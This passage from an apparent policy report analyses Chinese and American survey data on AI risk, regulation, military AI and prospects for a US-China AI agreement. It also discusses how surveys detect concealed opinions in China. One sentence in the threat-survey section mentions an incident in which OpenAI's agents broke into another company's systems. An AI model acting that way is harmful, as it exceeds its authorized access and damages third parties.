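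The Statistics Law, as amended in September 2024, still requires foreigners to apply for approval. Foreign companies can't avoid this requirement by opening a polling business in China either. The 2024 nationwide *Special Administrative Measures (Negative List) for Foreign Investment Access*, issued by China's economic planning agency and the Ministry of Commerce, bars foreign investment in social surveys and allows it in market surveys only through joint ventures.

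The 2004 rules ban surveys that may, among other things, endanger national unity or territorial integrity, harm the national interest, disrupt ethnic solidarity or undermine social stability, but they don't list banned questions. Questions about Taiwan's status, ethnic policy or one-party rule are the most likely to break these rules, but an official could stretch "the national interest" to cover almost anything about the United States. Fines are at most 30,000 yuan (roughly $4,000). A polling firm has more to fear from losing its licence, which lasts three years and is open only to firms with no major offence in the previous two years. Firms probably drop many awkward questions before any official sees them.

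Researchers have asked some very direct questions. In 2020 a team of American political scientists, working with a private market research firm, surveyed about 4,000 people online, asking whether they supported Xi's leadership and whether they would join a protest against the government.

### Why most samples are online

Foreign sponsors can still get a national sample. In 2025, NORC ran a survey for the Chicago Council that NORC's *Chinese Public Opinion Survey* describes as nationally representative. But most of the recent academic surveys use online panels.

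Online surveys are cheaper and quicker than face-to-face interviews, and they may also get franker answers. An article in China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese politics, gives the example of a stranger who comes to the door, asks about a respondent's income and family, then asks whether the respondent trusts the Communist Party and types the answer into a tablet. Rachel Myrick and Chen Wang chose an online survey for their experiment on Chinese views of American politics because respondents can stay anonymous. They also didn't mention their American universities beforehand, in case that made people less truthful.

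Online panels miss a lot of people, however. In *Domestic Polarization and International Rivalry*, Myrick and Wang describe online respondents in China as better educated, richer, more urban and more interested in politics than the population. Pollsters usually set quotas for age and sex, but a sample with the right number of women in their thirties may still consist mostly of graduates living in Shanghai. Myrick and Wang argue that online respondents deserve attention because they are more politically active. That is a fair defence for a study of politically engaged opinion, but a survey used to report what "the Chinese public" thinks of AI should include farmers and pensioners as well.

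### Counting statements instead of answering

Preference falsification means giving an answer that seems safe or expected instead of one's real view. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term to explain why the Soviet Union declined so fast. If most people hide their discontent, each underestimates how many others share it, and the government looks secure until very late.

Pressure to keep quiet comes from other citizens as well as the state. *Reputational Self-Censorship*, a study of the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu, deals with people who withhold their views because they expect others to disapprove. Someone who thinks China should trust the United States more might keep quiet for that reason, even if no official would care.

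Researchers look for hidden opinions with a list experiment, which never asks anyone to answer the sensitive question on its own. Suppose that 2,000 people take part (all the numbers in this example are invented). Half of them, group A, read four harmless statements, such as "I prefer tea to coffee", and report only *how many* they agree with. Group B gets the same four and a fifth, "I support the government's policy toward the United States". The counts come out like this:

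| Statements accepted | Group A (four statements) | Group B (five statements) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 30 |
| 1 | 260 | 130 |
| 2 | 400 | 310 |
| 3 | 220 | 310 |
| 4 | 60 | 170 |
| 5 | – | 50 |
| Average | 1.96 | 2.61 |

Chance decided who went into which group, so both groups should agree with the harmless statements equally often. The fifth statement must account for the rest:

2.61 − 1.96 = 0.65

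About 65 percent of people therefore support the policy. If 92 percent say they do when asked directly, the estimate of preference falsification is 92 − 65 = 27 points.

The method is imprecise because the harmless statements add noise. With these counts, the margin of error on the 65 percent is about ±9 points, compared with less than ±2 on the direct question. The study would have an 80 percent chance of detecting only concealment of about 14 points or more, so a small study that finds "no significant falsification" may have missed a substantial amount.

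The other weakness is that the method doesn't always hide people's answers. The 30 people in group B who answered zero revealed that they don't support the policy. A nervous person whose true count is zero might answer one, which makes support look higher than it is. Researchers try to avoid this by choosing the harmless statements so that few people would reject them all.

### How much Chinese respondents hide

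Estimates for China run from nothing to 28 points. Nearly all of them concern support for the government or trust in it.

The American team that asked about Xi in 2020 asked its questions both directly and through list experiments, in June and again in November. When asked directly in June, 94 percent supported Xi's leadership, 91 percent thought the government worked for the people and 86 percent thought China's system of government was best. In the list experiments, the figures were between 65 and 70 percent, about 65 percent and just over 50 percent, respectively. The team's article gives the average overstatement as 28.5 points in its introduction and 25.5 in its conclusion. Both are about double the 14 points that a review of 21 studies found for authoritarian governments, and far above the 7 points that other researchers found for Vladimir Putin in Russia.

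The team also thought its estimates of support were too high, because people who worry about online surveillance may not trust a list either. Its evidence is that estimated support was highest for the statement that named Xi, the one it would be most dangerous to oppose. That could be right, but people may also like Xi more than the system.

Other online studies have also found substantial self-censorship. Robinson and Tannenberg (2018), in *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, ran four list experiments on common measures of support for the government and found self-censorship of 16 to 22 percentage points. Nicholson and Huang's *Making the List* reports that Li, Shi and Zhu found the share of people who distrusted national leaders to be 28 points higher than the share who would admit it. Nicholson and Huang's own estimates of self-censorship about trust in local and central government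 are lower, at 5 to 14 points.

The lowest estimate comes from the political scientist Wenfang Tang, who put list experiments into the Chinese part of the World Values Survey and found no falsification. The 2020 team blames his design. Some of his harmless statements, such as attending a sports match once a week, were easy to check, and interviewers in face-to-face surveys have seen people count the statements on their fingers. But the larger estimates may be too high for the country as a whole. Robinson and Tannenberg's sample was younger, richer and more urban than China's population, and they found the most self-censorship among wealthy, urban, female and younger people. The 2020 survey, which also had quotas for income and province, found large gaps too, so a skewed sample can't fully explain the larger estimates.

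*Lying or Believing?* (Jiang and Yang, 2016) studies concealment without a list experiment. It compares answers to a national survey from before and after a political purge that hit Shanghai in 2006, while the survey was under way. One measure used direct questions about support for the state, and the other used less direct questions meant to capture actual support. In an earlier draft, Jiang and Yang report that expressed support rose dramatically after the purge. Some residents may have welcomed the purge, but such a fast rise was probably due more to caution.

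The main evidence for doubting that people censor themselves in surveys comes from how often they skip questions. *In Search of Self-Censorship* (Shen and Truex, 2021) reports that in many authoritarian countries people skip questions about the government no more often than people in democracies do, which suggests that the questions aren't very frightening. But it found more self-censorship where nobody can compete for the top office in an election, as in China. Skipping is also a poor test of fear, since a frightened person can tick "strongly support" instead. In China, women, older people and the lower and middle classes seem most reticent when measured by skipped questions, whereas women, the young and the wealthy seem most reticent in Robinson and Tannenberg's list experiments.

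For most purposes, Chinese respondents' answers to direct questions about the government probably overstate support by 5 to 28 points. More of the recent online evidence falls near the top of that range.

### Is AI cooperation a sensitive subject?

A question about AI talks is much less sensitive than one about Xi. Beijing has publicly endorsed the dialogue with Washington, so supporting cooperation means agreeing with the government. Any respondents who hide their views are therefore more likely to be opponents of the talks, and their concealment would make support for cooperation look higher than it is.

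How sensitive a question is depends on which step of cooperation it asks about. Dai (2014) found in a list experiment in Beijing that people censored themselves more on some issues than on others. Asking whether American inspectors should enter Chinese data centres raises the issue of national sovereignty, and the safe answer may well be no. Asking whether the Chinese government would keep its side of a bargain raises the issue of trust in the government, where list experiments have found the most concealment. Most Americans in one poll said they didn't trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply, but no pollster could get a comparable figure from Chinese respondents by asking them directly.

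Chinese respondents probably conceal their views less on a general question about AI cooperation than on support for the regime, but the concealment still makes American and Chinese percentages hard to compare. If 80 percent in each country said yes to the same question, the Chinese figure would be less certain.

Researchers can ask ordinary Chinese people about policy toward the United States, as Myrick and Wang did in an experiment in March 2022. They surveyed 2,046 adults through the survey company Qualtrics, with quotas for age and sex. A random half first read four screens of text and pictures about the bitter division between Democrats and Republicans, with the text adapted from the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. The other half read nothing. Everyone then answered questions about how strong the United States would become and how assertive China should be toward it,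 overall and on six issues that included Taiwan, trade and cybersecurity.

The text made no detectable difference to how assertive people wanted China to be (p = 0.9). With about 1,000 people in each half, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a shift of an eighth of a standard deviation, so any effect it missed was probably small. People spent a median of 65 seconds reading, and afterwards they were less likely to think that the two American parties agree, which suggests that they absorbed the text but didn't think it mattered for Chinese policy.

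A similar experiment on AI could replace the text about American politics with the racing and shared-risk articles. The answers would need careful wording, because when Myrick and Wang asked what an "assertive" foreign policy meant, the vast majority chose defending China's interests more resolutely, which is hard to oppose. An article that criticized China's own AI policy would also be much harder to use in a survey than text from the *People's Daily*.

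### Fear, belief and one-sided news

If a survey finds that 80 percent of Chinese respondents agree with their government's position on AI and the United States, they may sincerely agree, be afraid to disagree, or have heard no other view. A Chinese leader considering a joint safety agreement would be in a different position in each case.

If people are afraid to answer honestly, their answers would change as soon as the official position did. Polls would show approval whether China's leader signed a deal or walked away from one, and he would not know how many people privately objected. Some people may like the United States more than they dare admit, while others may think their government is too soft on it.

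It is harder to change the minds of people who believe the official position. Those convinced that AI needs common rules will support an agreement and may be disappointed if it fails, while those convinced that Washington uses safety rules to hold China back will resent a deal, even one their own leader has come to want.

The third possibility is that people are sincere but have heard only one side. China spends heavily on blocking foreign websites, and a respondent who has read only state media on AI will repeat what she has read. If so, a leader could prepare the public for an agreement by changing the coverage. But support won this way would be fragile, because a leaked document or an accident blamed on the Americans could expose people to a story they hadn't heard.

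A list experiment can detect whether people hide their views out of fear, but not whether one-sided news shaped their sincere views. Repeated interviews help a little. Three surveys in China found that people's preferences on political institutions, economic policy and nationalist policy were about as stable over a month or a year as in democracies. So people weren't making up their answers on the spot, but reading the same one-sided news every month could also keep their answers stable.

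Myrick and Wang's results are evidence against the idea that respondents simply repeat what state media tells them. The *People's Daily* text described the United States as tearing itself apart, yet the typical respondent in both groups expected American foreign policy to stay about the same, and on average people thought the country would become only slightly weaker. The respondents were politically interested internet users, who may be better at discounting propaganda than other people. One-sided news probably explains more of people's views on AI agreements than of their views of the United States in general, because most people have had much less time to form a view on AI agreements. A researcher could test this by giving a random half of respondents an argument against the official position and interviewing everyone again a month later, if the statistics office approved the questionnaire.

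## What Chinese respondents say about the United States and AI

Few Chinese respondents call the United States a friend, but most want their government to cooperate with Washington at least some of the time. They are more hopeful about AI than Americans are, though many fear losing their jobs to it, and they prefer national AI rules to international ones. Students at two elite Beijing universities were asked the most direct question about cooperating with the United States on AI in 2024. The national surveys that the Carter Center, Tsinghua University and Ipsos have published since then include nothing comparable.

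### Relations with the United States

NORC interviewed 1,002 Chinese adults by phone between 25 April and 16 June 2025 for the Chicago Council and the Carter Center, a non-profit that former US president Jimmy Carter founded. Interviewers dialed mobile numbers at random, and the margin of error was ±4.1 points after weighting. Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues report in *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States* that 17 percent saw the United States as a friend of China and 83 percent did not. A similar share, 18 percent, saw Japan as a friend.

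Sixty-one percent of Chinese respondents wanted a mixed policy toward Washington, about the same share as among Americans, while 23 percent wanted mainly friendly cooperation and 15 percent wanted mainly to limit American power. Their biggest fears also involved the United States. Fifty-seven percent called a possible conflict over Taiwan a major threat to China, and 55 percent said the same of economic competition with the United States. But 71 percent thought trade with the United States did more to strengthen China's national security than to weaken it.

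On 12 May, while the interviews were under way, the two governments announced a tariff truce. The share of respondents who saw the United States as a friend was 13 percent before the announcement and 20 percent after it, and support for a policy of friendly cooperation rose from 18 to 28 percent. The published shares imply that about half the interviews came before the announcement. With about 500 people in each group and the reported loss of precision, chance is an unlikely explanation only for gaps of at least six or seven points. The rise in support for cooperation is well above that threshold, while the rise in the share who saw the United States as a friend barely reaches it. People who answered the phone in April may also have differed from those who answered in June.

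Answers also varied with respondents' views of which country had the stronger economy. Among those who said the United States, 32 percent favored friendly cooperation. Among those who said China, 25 percent favored limiting American power, ten points more than in the whole sample. If views of AI strength matter in the same way, news of successful Chinese models could make some people less interested in a deal, but the Chicago Council and the Carter Center didn't report any question about AI.

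*Threat and Opportunity* (Zeller, Sexton and Liu, 2026) presents two later surveys from China Pulse, a project of the Carter Center and Emory University. A Chinese company drew both samples from its own panel. The first survey was a trial run with 1,428 people in July and August 2025. The second ran from 27 October 2025 to 1 January 2026 and included 2,506 adults, with quotas for age, sex and region.

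Chinese respondents' average feeling toward the United States, on a scale from 0 to 100, slipped from 37 to 34, close to the average of 37 that Americans gave China on Pew's scale in September 2026. Over the same months, the share of Chinese respondents who agreed that the United States threatened China's national security rose from 61 to 73 percent. Among those who agreed, 83 percent saw a threat over Taiwan and 80 percent from American economic influence, but only 31 percent from American political values.

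Most respondents still thought the two countries had common interests. Seventy-five percent saw them in economics and trade, 71 percent in global security, 68 percent in technological innovation and 53 percent in public health, but only 29 percent in education. Technological innovation is the closest that Zeller and colleagues come to AI. Respondents who saw common interests there could have been thinking of joint research, of buying American chips or of both countries wanting better technology, which is also a reason to compete.

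Asked about American restrictions on Chinese students and workers, 40 percent of Chinese respondents wanted Beijing to restrict Americans in China in the same way, 32 percent wanted to keep Chinese policy as it was, and 28 percent wanted to attract more Americans. Those who wanted matching restrictions would probably prefer an AI agreement with the same duties for both countries to one that let the United States keep its export controls while China accepted limits.

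### What Tsinghua's security survey adds

Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) surveys Chinese opinion on security every year. Its job includes explaining Chinese policy to foreigners, so it has some incentive to highlight certain results. But it publishes detailed results for two questions about AI that the American sponsors didn't ask.

CISS's *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025) covers 2,000 valid responses to an online survey in July and September 2025, with quotas for sex, age, region and urban or rural residence. About 79 percent thought the United States was trying to contain China's development and rise, while 13 percent thought it wanted healthy competition and 15 percent thought it wanted to cooperate so that both could prosper. Average favorability toward the United States was 2.38 on a five-point scale, up from 1.85 a year earlier.

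CISS also asked respondents to score how much room the two countries had to cooperate in different fields. Economics and trade came first, at 3.31 out of 5, followed by exchanges between people, international security and technological innovation. Climate change and public health, which American and European diplomats often treat as the easy subjects, scored lower than technological innovation, and regional conflicts such as Ukraine scored lowest. Respondents weren't judging a particular proposal, though, and AI safety was not on the list.

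To measure the effect of news, CISS had some respondents read positive, negative or neutral reports about trade between the two countries before rating the United States out of 100. The average rating was 41 among people who read nothing, 48 after positive reports, 50 after neutral ones and 35 after negative ones. Myrick and Wang's *People's Daily* text had no such effect, but they measured views on Chinese policy, while CISS measured feelings, which may be easier to change. In the CISS experiment, 49 percent of people who read positive reports completely supported trade countermeasures, compared with 56 percent of those who read nothing. That difference is close to what chance could produce if the groups had about 500 people each.

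### AI among the threats to China

CISS asked how threatening each of 17 security challenges was to China, from "very low" to "very high". The two about AI were the emergence of uncontrolled artificial general intelligence or superintelligence (systems that match or exceed people across most tasks) and the use of AI in nuclear, chemical and biological fields. The published percentages for each challenge add up to 102.6, apparently because CISS divided by too few people. The table scales them back to 100 and combines the top two and bottom two answers.

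| Threat to China | High | Medium | Low | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China strategic competition | 58% | 27% | 13% | 3% |
| Technological blockade and decoupling | 43% | 32% | 23% | 3% |
| AI in nuclear, chemical and biological fields | 34% | 34% | 28% | 4% |
| Uncontrolled general AI or superintelligence | 29% | 30% | 37% | 4% |
| Nuclear war | 24% | 26% | 44% | 6% |

Uncontrolled AI ranked 13th of the 17 threats by average score, above nuclear war. About three in ten respondents rated it a high threat, a substantial minority for a danger that had not yet caused a well-known accident. The survey took place a year before OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, and it is unclear how widely Chinese media covered that incident or how it affected opinion.

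More respondents rated being cut off from foreign technology as a high threat (43 percent) than losing control of AI (29 percent). A Chinese politician who opposed an agreement could present American safety proposals as another attempt to hold China back, and many people would be ready to believe it. AI's use in weapons may be the most promising subject for a joint safety agreement, since only 28 percent rated that threat as low, compared with 37 percent for losing control of AI.

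Respondents rated how much each challenge threatens *China*, so someone who thinks superintelligence would endanger everyone might still rate the threat as medium because other countries face it too. The scores also can't be compared with Politico's finding that 63 percent of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, because Politico asked whether something could happen, while the Chinese respondents rated how much of a threat it posed.

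### Does optimism mean little concern?

Reports on Chinese opinion often contrast Chinese optimism about AI with American fear, and surveys do show a large gap in how many people see AI as beneficial. A widely quoted comparison comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which compiles surveys from more than 30 countries. *China's AI optimism isn't what it seems*, an essay by Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, gives its figures as more than 85 percent of Chinese respondents and under 45 percent of Americans seeing AI as more beneficial than harmful. Xinhua's *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026) gives a Chinese figure of 69 percent, still far above the American one, but doesn't name the survey.

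Morgan Stanley found that 80 percent of its Chinese respondents used AI at least once a week, compared with 54 percent of its American respondents. Ipsos found that 83 percent of Chinese respondents were excited by products and services that use AI, compared with 33 percent of American respondents. *Zakaj Kitajsko manj skrbi distopija umetne inteligence kot ZDA?*, an article on the Slovenian news site 24ur that summarizes CNN's reporting, reports both results.

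None of these questions measured worry. Someone who thinks AI will do more good than harm may still expect to be harmed by it. Chinese workers were much more pessimistic when asked about their own jobs. In 2025 the Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business in Beijing surveyed about 11,800 working professionals, and 85.5 percent thought they might face unemployment within three years because of AI, according to The Star's *Sink or swim* (2026). That figure includes people who thought unemployment was possible but not likely. It would probably be lower in a sample that included farmers and builders, because professionals do the desk work that current AI handles best.

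Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, found similar worries although it sells AI products. Its research institute surveyed more than 3,000 internet users, and nearly 80 percent feared that AI would devalue their professional skills. Younger respondents reported more anxiety about work. *How Chinese make sense of the AI future*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, also estimates that about 72 percent of Chinese workers have jobs that require physical presence, compared with 47 percent of American workers. If that estimate is right, a Chinese national average can show little anxiety even when office workers are anxious.

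Some Chinese groups may worry more than Americans about AI in daily life. In the 2024 survey of students at two Beijing universities, 49 percent reported little or no worry about AI's effects on their lives, and 31 percent were worried. A year earlier, 72 percent of American adults had reported little or no worry when asked an identically worded question. The 23-point gap doesn't prove that Chinese people worry more, because university students don't represent adults in general and AI advanced between the surveys. But the students' answers suggest that people can be both optimistic and worried about AI, since 80 percent thought it would do more good than harm.

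For *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues asked 60 people in China and 52 in Germany to rate short descriptions of what AI might do in the next decade. The Chinese participants were more optimistic about AI's benefits to society, but their overall judgment of a scenario depended about equally on its risks (a coefficient of −0.46) and its benefits (+0.48). Among the Germans, benefits counted for about twice as much as risks (+0.72 against −0.34). The samples were small and made up of people the researchers could easily reach, so the result is only a hint about how Chinese people reason. Brauner and colleagues also cite an earlier study that found Chinese respondents more accepting of AI than Germans but no less afraid of it.

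Qian traces the mixture to the mass layoffs of the 1990s, when more than 24 million state-sector workers lost their jobs. People learned then that they couldn't stop economic upheaval and had to adapt, so enthusiasm about AI may partly be a way of keeping up. Xinhua also cites a society used to rapid change, but as a reason for optimism, along with AI's practical benefits and stronger legal safeguards. The two explanations are hard to tell apart in a poll, because someone who uses AI eagerly for fear of being left behind gives the same answer as someone who likes it.

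Trust in the state offers a different explanation. The communications firm Edelman found that 86 percent of Chinese respondents and 39 percent of Americans trusted their own government to do what is right. The largest estimate of how much distrust Chinese respondents conceal is 28 points, and subtracting it would still leave 58 percent. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told CNN that Chinese people strongly believe the government will step in if something goes seriously wrong with AI. People who believe this can be aware of the danger without feeling any urgency about it. They may also see less need for an agreement with Washington if they think Beijing can handle the problem alone.

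### Rules for AI and machines that kill

In Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country experiment, Chinese respondents preferred national to international AI rules. They were among the strongest supporters of regulating AI, along with the British and Americans. Like Americans, they preferred to have government authorities write the rules rather than technology firms.

Chinese respondents preferred AI rules that protect people's safety to rules that promote innovation, but the preference was too weak to be statistically significant (p ≈ 0.07). Americans' preference for safety was among the strongest. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people give more weight to growth in countries that have large AI industries and have been wealthy for less time.

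This experiment provides the best evidence against treating Chinese support for regulation as support for a joint safety agreement. A Chinese respondent may want strict rules that Beijing writes mainly to help Chinese AI develop in an orderly way. That respondent would approve of the government's current policy and might see an agreement that slowed AI down as a loss. But the experiment didn't remind respondents that national rules can't control what American companies build.

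*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports on a survey about military AI that Ipsos conducted in January 2026, ten months before Trump and Xi reached their understanding on the subject. Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including China. Respondents rated the appropriateness of six military uses of AI on a scale from 1 to 7. Three uses involved no lethal force, such as analyzing satellite images to find supply routes. The other three involved lethal force, and ranged from identifying targets to a defense system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

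The autonomous system, which kills on its own, was the least popular use in every country, including China. People in China and Taiwan were more supportive of military AI overall, and the gap between lethal and non-lethal uses was smaller there than in Europe. Average support for the autonomous system fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain, so Chinese respondents on average did not reject it.

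The comparison is limited because the questionnaire was translated from German and the item described a defensive system, which sounds more acceptable than one that attacks. It is also unclear whether the US-China understanding would cover a machine that fires at approaching vehicles.

Across the nine countries, people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. Someone who rated the risks two points higher on the seven-point scale was about 0.2 points more supportive, after the researchers controlled for perceived benefits, views on military force and other factors. The link was fairly similar across countries. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that people who think AI is powerful and dangerous may conclude that their own country needs it while others are building it. They also suggest that high risk scores may simply reflect a belief that AI matters a lot.

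If the first explanation is right, stressing the risks both countries share could backfire in China as well as in the United States. Warning people that AI is dangerous would make them want protection, and some would look to a stronger Chinese military for it. But the researchers interviewed each person only once, so they can't show what effect a warning would have. The people who thought AI most beneficial were also much more supportive of its military use, and that link was over four times as strong. In a country as optimistic about AI as China, hope for the technology may explain more of the support for military AI than fear of rivals does.

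### The students' answer on cooperation

In April 2024, a month before the first official US-China talks on AI, Corvino and Li surveyed 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University. They posted the survey on each university's "Treehole", an online forum open only to current students, and paid participants between 3 and 20 yuan. The Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, published the results as *Survey* (Corvino and Li 2024).

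One item asked students whether they agreed with the statement "AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States". Most students (60.7 percent) disagreed, while 25.7 percent agreed and 13.6 percent were neutral or uncertain. The results combine "agree" with "strongly agree", so they don't show how firmly students held either view.

The statement is about whether cooperation is necessary. A student could disagree with it without wanting cooperation, perhaps because she thinks AI will be unsafe whatever the two governments do. The statement also doesn't define "cooperation", so some of the 61 percent may have had occasional talks in mind and others joint laboratories.

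People tend to agree with survey statements, which would make the 61 percent too low, because agreeing here meant saying that cooperation was unnecessary. But Beijing officially favored talks on AI safety, so disagreeing was the politically comfortable answer, which would make the figure too high. The students gave their WeChat IDs to receive payment, so they couldn't be sure of anonymity. Corvino and Li note that the results on cooperation and regulation both matched the government's preferences.

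The other answers show how little the 61 percent reveals about support for limits.

| Students' view, April 2024 | Agreed | Disagreed | Neutral or uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be developed safely without US-China cooperation | 25.7% | 60.7% | 13.6% |
| Large-scale AI development should pause for at least six months worldwide | 35.2% | 43.3% | 21% |
| AI will do more good than harm for society | 80% | 7.5% | 12.5% |
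| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85.3% | 6.0% | 8.7% |
| AI could eventually threaten the human race | 17.3% | 63.7% | 19.0% |

A worldwide pause would restrain both countries, so it is closer to a reciprocal limit than anything the national surveys covered. Only 35 percent of the students wanted a pause, while 61 percent disagreed that AI would be safe without cooperation. If everyone answered both questions, at least a quarter of all the students disagreed with that statement but did not support a pause. They may have wanted a milder kind of cooperation, or thought that a pause would keep China behind the United States.

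American adults had been more supportive of a pause. In a 2023 survey by Rethink Priorities, a research organization, 51 percent supported one and 25 percent opposed it. The question mentioned technology leaders who had signed an open letter calling for a pause, which may have raised support, and the letter was a year old by the time the students answered. The Center for Long-Term AI, a Beijing research group, also asked Chinese respondents about a six-month pause. Twenty-seven percent supported pausing work on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and another 6 percent supported pausing all research on large models. The total, about a third, is close to the students' 35 percent. In the Center's survey, 91 percent also wanted a mandatory ethics and safety framework for large models used in social services, so the reluctance to pause development did not extend to rules.

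The students' answers are useful mainly as a guide to the views of people who may one day hold office or run AI companies, and Corvino and Li warn against extending them to the rest of China. In the seven-country experiment, people with degrees, high incomes and professional jobs cared less than others about putting safety before innovation. If that difference holds in China, the wider public could be more willing than these students to accept a pause. Nobody knows whether the wider public would support cooperation more or less than the students do.

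The survey's age is a bigger problem. The students answered before DeepSeek and other Chinese developers released models that rivaled the best American ones, before the 2025 tariff war and before Xi and Trump's talks in 2026. The 2025 surveys show that Chinese opinion of the United States can change within weeks, so a new survey of the same two universities could produce quite different results.

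### Where the answers can be compared

Pollsters have asked national samples in both countries only a few similarly worded questions. The table leaves out questions that differ in ways that probably matter.

| Question | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Mix cooperation with limits toward the other country (Chicago Council) | 61% | 60% |
| AI is more beneficial than harmful (Stanford HAI) | Over 85% | Under 45% |
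| Excited about AI products and services (Ipsos) | 83% | 33% |
| Trust own government to do what is right (Edelman) | 86% | 39% |
| Rules for safety or for innovation (Lundgren and Tallberg) | No clear preference | Safety |
| Rules by government or by firms (Lundgren and Tallberg) | Government | Government |
| National or international rules (Lundgren and Tallberg) | National | No clear preference |

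The two publics look most alike in their views of relations with each other and least alike in their views of AI. American demand for AI safety seems considerably stronger, which weakens the hope that a shared fear of AI will bring the two countries together. The difference also suggests that a Chinese leader would have more to explain if he accepted limits on AI than if he improved relations with Washington, which many Chinese people already favor when the news is good.

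Translation could account for part of the differences on AI, and so could online panels in China, which overrepresent educated city dwellers. But neither could fully explain a gap of 40 or 50 points. The differences in the seven-country experiment are much smaller, and a better Chinese sample might change them.

### What the national surveys left out

None of these national surveys asked Chinese respondents whether they would support an AI agreement with the United States. Pollsters have asked Americans at least a rough version of that question, and they overwhelmingly favored working with China on AI risks. Without a comparable Chinese figure, it would be wrong to say that both publics want a deal.

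The surveys also had no questions on whether Chinese respondents would welcome an incident channel, common safety tests or a limit that American inspectors could check. Respondents rated the room for cooperation in "technological innovation", but were not asked whether China should share its models or build advanced AI with American companies. They were also not asked whether they would trust Washington to keep its side of an agreement. Since 79 percent are convinced that the United States wants to contain China, most may well distrust its promises, much as most Americans distrust Beijing's.

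Pollsters also have not asked Chinese respondents a version of the trade-off questions common in American polls. They could ask people to choose between developing AI safely and catching up with the United States, or between strict rules and a Chinese lead. Chinese respondents only weakly preferred safety over innovation even when no rival was mentioned, and that preference might disappear if the question named the United States.

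CISS could close much of this gap by adding two items to its survey. It already asks people how threatening uncontrolled AI is and how much room China and the United States have to cooperate in different fields. Adding AI safety to those fields would show whether the respondents who fear the technology most also see room to work with the United States on it. CISS could then ask a random half of its 2,000 respondents about the students' statement and the other half about the opposite version, that AI will be developed safely *only if* China and the United States cooperate.

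## What the polls can tell about political feasibility

Even if polls found that most Americans favored a verified limit on AI with China, that support could produce a lasting policy only if people meant what they told pollsters and enough of them cared for politicians to notice. Party leaders would also have to refrain from turning their own voters against the deal, Congress would have to accept it, and the next president would have to keep it. Polls are much better evidence about the early conditions than the later ones.

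### Real opinions and guesses

Many answers about AI inspections are bound to be non-attitudes, made up on the spot. *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues* (Guisinger and Saunders 2016) gives an idea of how common non-attitudes are in foreign policy. The 2012 survey put nine questions to about 2,000 people, with a short description of each policy. Sixty-nine percent had no opinion on whether the United States should make more use of the World Trade Organization's procedure for settling disputes. On shifting the military's focus to China, 37 percent of Democrats and 28 percent of Republicans had no opinion.

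Fewer people are undecided in polls on AI agreements than in polls on trade disputes, although AI standards are hardly a more familiar subject. In the AI Policy Institute's June question on shared international standards, 55 percent were in favor and 26 percent against, leaving 19 percent undecided. Some of the 81 percent who picked a side were probably guessing.

If people without a view choose at random, they add equally to both sides, so guessing alone can't create a majority. At most 52 percent of the institute's respondents could have been guessing this way, because half of the guessers would be among the 26 percent against. Even then, the 29-point lead would come entirely from people with real views.

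Respondents who guess rarely choose at random, and when the proposal in a question is to manage AI "responsibly", nearly all of them will choose the same side. Their answers are also easy to change. When Guisinger and Saunders told some respondents that experts favored using the trade procedure more, agreement among Democrats rose from 18 percent to about 35 percent, by the published estimates.

Pollsters could estimate how many respondents are guessing by asking the same people the same question twice. Someone who picks a side at random each time has a 50 percent chance of switching, so if 15 percent switch and nobody has really changed their mind, about 30 percent were guessing. No pollster appears to have done this with a question about an AI agreement with China.

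Many respondents want both to beat China and to cooperate with it. They can sincerely want both, although the combination can look like another sign of empty answers. They probably have no settled view of which goal should take priority when the two conflict, and both sides in a campaign would try to persuade them.

The best reply to this skepticism is that sponsors with opposing interests, from Gallup's partner to the AI Policy Institute, keep finding majorities for caution. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, a university center with no obvious stake, found one too. Its *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026, in which 65 percent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, as did 53 percent of Republicans and 43 percent of people who expected AI's effects to be very positive.

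The political scientists Joshua Kertzer and Thomas Zeitzoff argue that the public often lacks information about foreign affairs but still has principles, according to the Weatherhead Center's *Elite Cues or Social Cues?*. Their explanation fits this evidence. Polls are stable on caution about a powerful technology and distrust of Beijing, which are matters of principle, but most people don't know how inspections would work.

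Polls by rival sponsors are much better evidence of a majority for safety than of a majority for working with China. The Nuclear Threat Initiative and Americans for Responsible Innovation found the most support for AI talks with Beijing, and both favor tighter controls. No sponsor that opposes tighter controls seems to have asked a comparable question.

### AI in the November midterms

Most voters encountered AI in the 2026 midterm elections through data centers. In an NBC News exit poll, 23 percent of voters called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). But Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, found that AI ranked last among the factors driving people's votes, at 1 percent (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

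Both results can be right, because NBC let voters call any number of issues crucial, whereas the 1 percent seems to come from a question that made them pick one. The phrase "data centers" also brings electricity bills to mind more than "AI" does. A voter who cared most about the cost of living could have called data centers crucial because of their effect on her bills, and still have chosen prices as her main reason.

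The lower figure is the better guide for an agreement with China, because the agreement would be one issue among many and would not affect voters' electricity bills. If 1 percent of voters choose a candidate based on AI, and all of them switched from the president's party to the other over a deal, the party's margin would shrink by two points. The party could lose a close race, but that risk would stop few presidents from making a deal they wanted. By the same arithmetic, a president who signed a popular agreement would gain almost no votes.

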